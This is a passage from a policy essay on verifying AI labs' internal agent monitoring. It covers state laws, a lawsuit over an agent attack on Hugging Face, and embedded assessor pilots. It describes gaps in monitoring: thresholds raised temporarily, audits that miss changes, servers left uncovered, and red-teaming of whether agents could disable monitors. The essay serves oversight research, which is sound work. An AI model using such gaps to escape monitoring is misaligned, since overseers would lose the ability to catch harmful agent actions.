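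OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for California's SB 53, and said that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California might therefore have difficulty using SB 53 to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. Neither document contains the 5% sampling rate or the 30-minute alert target. The rule on false statements would apply to those figures if they had been untrue when OpenAI published them, but a later cut in the sampling rate from 5% to 1% would not make the October description false.

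Unlike the other two state laws, the Illinois law will require outside audits. Transformer points out that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is any good. A yearly audit can also miss a temporary change. If the engineer raised the threshold in February and restored it in November, an auditor who looked only at the current setting in December would find nothing wrong.

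The European Commission has broader powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act itself, so the Commission could object to a threshold of 75 even if the company had never published one.

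But the Commission would first have to find out, and it receives no continuous record of companies' settings. If a company listed its operating limits in its Model Report, the Commission could at least ask about them. The Act's rules also apply to models on the European market. One of its recitals suggests that they don't cover a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, so they may not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

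### A lawsuit over monitoring

Older laws can apply to statements a company makes outside its framework. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to comply with its own internal policies. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky practices, so a court might impose specific safeguards.

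These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the premise. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it.

A lawsuit is a slow way to check a setting. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and according to his complaint, OpenAI had answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the complaint is accurate, even a state's chief legal officer can struggle to obtain a company's monitoring records.

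### Whether enforcement makes companies vaguer

SB 53 could reward less informative frameworks, because a company's lawyers will advise it to make fewer commitments if the law punishes only broken ones. A developer that publishes a threshold range risks a penalty whenever an engineer makes a mistake, while one that promises "appropriate monitoring" risks very little. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project complained to Transformer that the state laws require publication without requiring safety practices to "meet any minimum bar for quality".

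It is hard to tell how much of the vagueness comes from the law. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 already relied on discretionary phrases before SB 53 took effect. Companies also have other reasons to avoid figures, such as how quickly monitors change. Vague promises also carry some risk, because Bonta attacks general assurances about monitoring as misleading in his complaint. A company that had published exact limits and kept to them could more easily answer that accusation.

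The better remedy is for a state to require every large developer to include operating limits in its framework, and to let each developer derive the values from its own safety case, much as British nuclear regulation does. New York may be able to do this because the RAISE Act will give its Department of Financial Services the authority to issue regulations, which Transformer suggests could specify what companies must put in their reports. The rule would need a quick procedure for amendments, or a company might keep a worse monitor to avoid the paperwork.

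### The proposal for embedded assessments

An outside assessor with access to a company's systems could check settings that the company never publishes. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent assessors work inside a developer with access comparable to that of employees doing similar work. They want these assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. On-site inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

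The assessors would see the monitoring systems, the rules that send some traffic to stronger monitors, and the queues of alerts waiting for review. They would also interview staff and read internal documents. If they asked for more, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

Charnock and colleagues think periodic assessments may be insufficient because monitoring arrangements change so often. They recommend a continuous presence, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a material change. Where that isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic visits with follow-up after such events, only as an interim measure.

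The assessors would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove findings for being unfavourable, and the assessors would say whether the redactions were material to their conclusions. One senior employee would be formally accountable for the developer's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government body if the other channels failed.

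Under this proposal, a continuous assessor might notice a threshold of 75 within days and raise it with the accountable employee. The public might not hear of it for three months, which is reasonable if the company has already restored the setting. Escalation to the board matters more for the reviewers' hours, because a manager who cut them to save money is unlikely to restore them because an assessor asks.

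The arrangement burdens the developer. Assessors will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and the developer has to supervise them and provide secure devices. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor, similar to the one-year restriction on some American bank examiners. They also accept that under a voluntary system, only the companies that take part are exposed to bad publicity. That would be a reason to make the assessments compulsory, or at least common to the whole industry.

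### The pilots of 2026

In early 2026, METR assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. In March, a METR employee also spent three weeks working on Anthropic's monitoring.

OpenAI hosted a similar exercise in the summer, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). Rein works for METR and Kaufman for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. For three weeks they had access to OpenAI's code, its internal documentation, and the prompts and configuration details of its monitors. They interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. People from the same two organisations separately investigated the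 Hugging Face attack.

| Exercise | Assessors and time | Scope | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring, March | One person for three weeks | Some of the monitoring systems | No reported test of how alerts reach reviewers |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July and August | Two people for three weeks | Mainly the share of agent activity under monitoring, and whether agents could disable it | The system as it stood on 21 July |
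| The Hugging Face attack, July and August | Six days on site | The behaviour of the agents involved | No questions to the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data |

Access to OpenAI's configuration details is the most promising part of these exercises, because an assessor needs those details to compare a tested setting with a running one. But Rein and Kaufman's account, published on 22 October, describes the situation three months earlier. OpenAI was changing its monitoring during their visit and extended its requirements in August. Their results could support a claim about the July configuration, but someone would have had to check how much of it was still in place in October.

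According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the assessors also agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they were not free to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They expected more transparency in future exercises.

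Such work can also take longer than planned. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack took six days on site instead of the planned two, and that the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing fees. The assessors had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### What became of the companies' promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded assessors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent assessors employee-like access. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

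Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded assessor, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of assessors had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An assessor that does have such business might hesitate to report that a client had cut its audit budget.

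Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks stronger. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that METR's team received laptops, office space and access to the internal tools employees use daily. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the team as openly as they do with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's assessments, but it may request the removal of kinds of information agreed in advance, such as sensitive customer data, and METR may then describe the removals publicly. Other assessors have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need approval before they publish.

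METR has also published outside reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, the one on misalignment in October and the one on automated research in November. These reviews examine Anthropic's written case, so they help establish what the company assumed about its monitoring. The embedded team would need to confirm that those assumptions still hold.

The team may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. That seems right for a general audit, but comparing a list of settings with their recorded values is a much smaller task. Software could do most of it, so six people should manage it if the company has kept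 the records.

The programme OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more limited than Altman's promise. thezvi's account quotes a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitors again. METR will also examine the alignment of models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

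Critics have focused on access to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

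This restriction matters less for checking a threshold than the critics suggest, because the assessor can read the value from a log. It matters more for detecting a cut in reviewers' hours, because an assessor would most likely hear of the cut from a tired reviewer, and a reviewer who must go through the company first may keep quiet.

Staff may have another reason to be cautious. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside assessors. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and such fear would hinder an assessor who depends on interviews, whoever is right about the dismissals.

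Both companies also negotiated hard over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as late as 5 October, both were seeking strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that assessors it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. The November terms give Apollo Research the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Apollo could then at least tell readers if OpenAI had not shown it a setting.

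### What an assessor would need

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify the safety claims a developer makes. A later post, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), lists such claims for monitoring, starting with coverage, the claim that the developer has monitors in all its internal deployments. The coding agent's company could add more specific claims, for example that its alert threshold never went above 70 between two dates. To check these, an assessor would need the tested configuration in writing and three kinds of evidence about the running one.

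A complete configuration history can reveal temporary changes that spot checks miss. Suppose an engineer raises the threshold to 75 every Friday to clear the queue and restores it that evening. An assessor who checks the setting on one random working day a month for four months has about a 41% chance (0.8^4) of never seeing the higher value. With the history, the assessor could find it in minutes. The history should give the old and new values, the time, the person responsible and the approver, as well as the reviewers' hours from their work records.

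The assessor also needs a way to check that the history is accurate. The monitor stores a score for each session, so every session that scored between 70 and 75 should appear in the reviewers' records. If those from Fridays are missing, the threshold was higher on Fridays, even if the history shows no change.

The assessor should check the monitor's coverage by repeating the company's daily comparison of the monitor's records with the model servers' independent records, preferably for every session. If that is impractical, the assessor can draw a random sample of 600 sessions from the servers' records. If all 600 also appear in the monitor's records, the assessor can be 95% confident that the monitor covers at least 99.5% of sessions.

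This comparison would miss a server that isn't in the company's inventory. To find one, the assessor could compare the computing power the company used with the amount the recorded sessions account for. If the sessions account for only 900 of every 1,000 hours of chip time, the other 100 need an explanation. This may be difficult in practice, because developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal computing, according to a METR finding noted by Charnock and colleagues.

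**Unannounced tests with known positives.** The assessor runs an independent version of the company's weekly test with staged harmful sessions. If a new tool's alerts never reach a reviewer, ten staged sessions sent through that tool would reveal it the same day. The tests are much worse at detecting a small change in a setting. Raising the threshold from 70 to 75 lowers the success rate from 85.5% to 81%, and the assessor would need about 400 staged sessions for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Reading the flagged sessions would take the reviewers about 120 hours. The assessor could find that change with far less work by checking the configuration history.

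The tests have to be unannounced because a manager who knew the date could borrow extra reviewers for the week. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option for timing an assessment. They also mention that developers could tag an assessor's traffic so that its alerts don't disrupt real work. For this test, the monitor and the reviewers should not see the tag, but the release system should be able to read it and block the staged code even if the reviewers approve the code.
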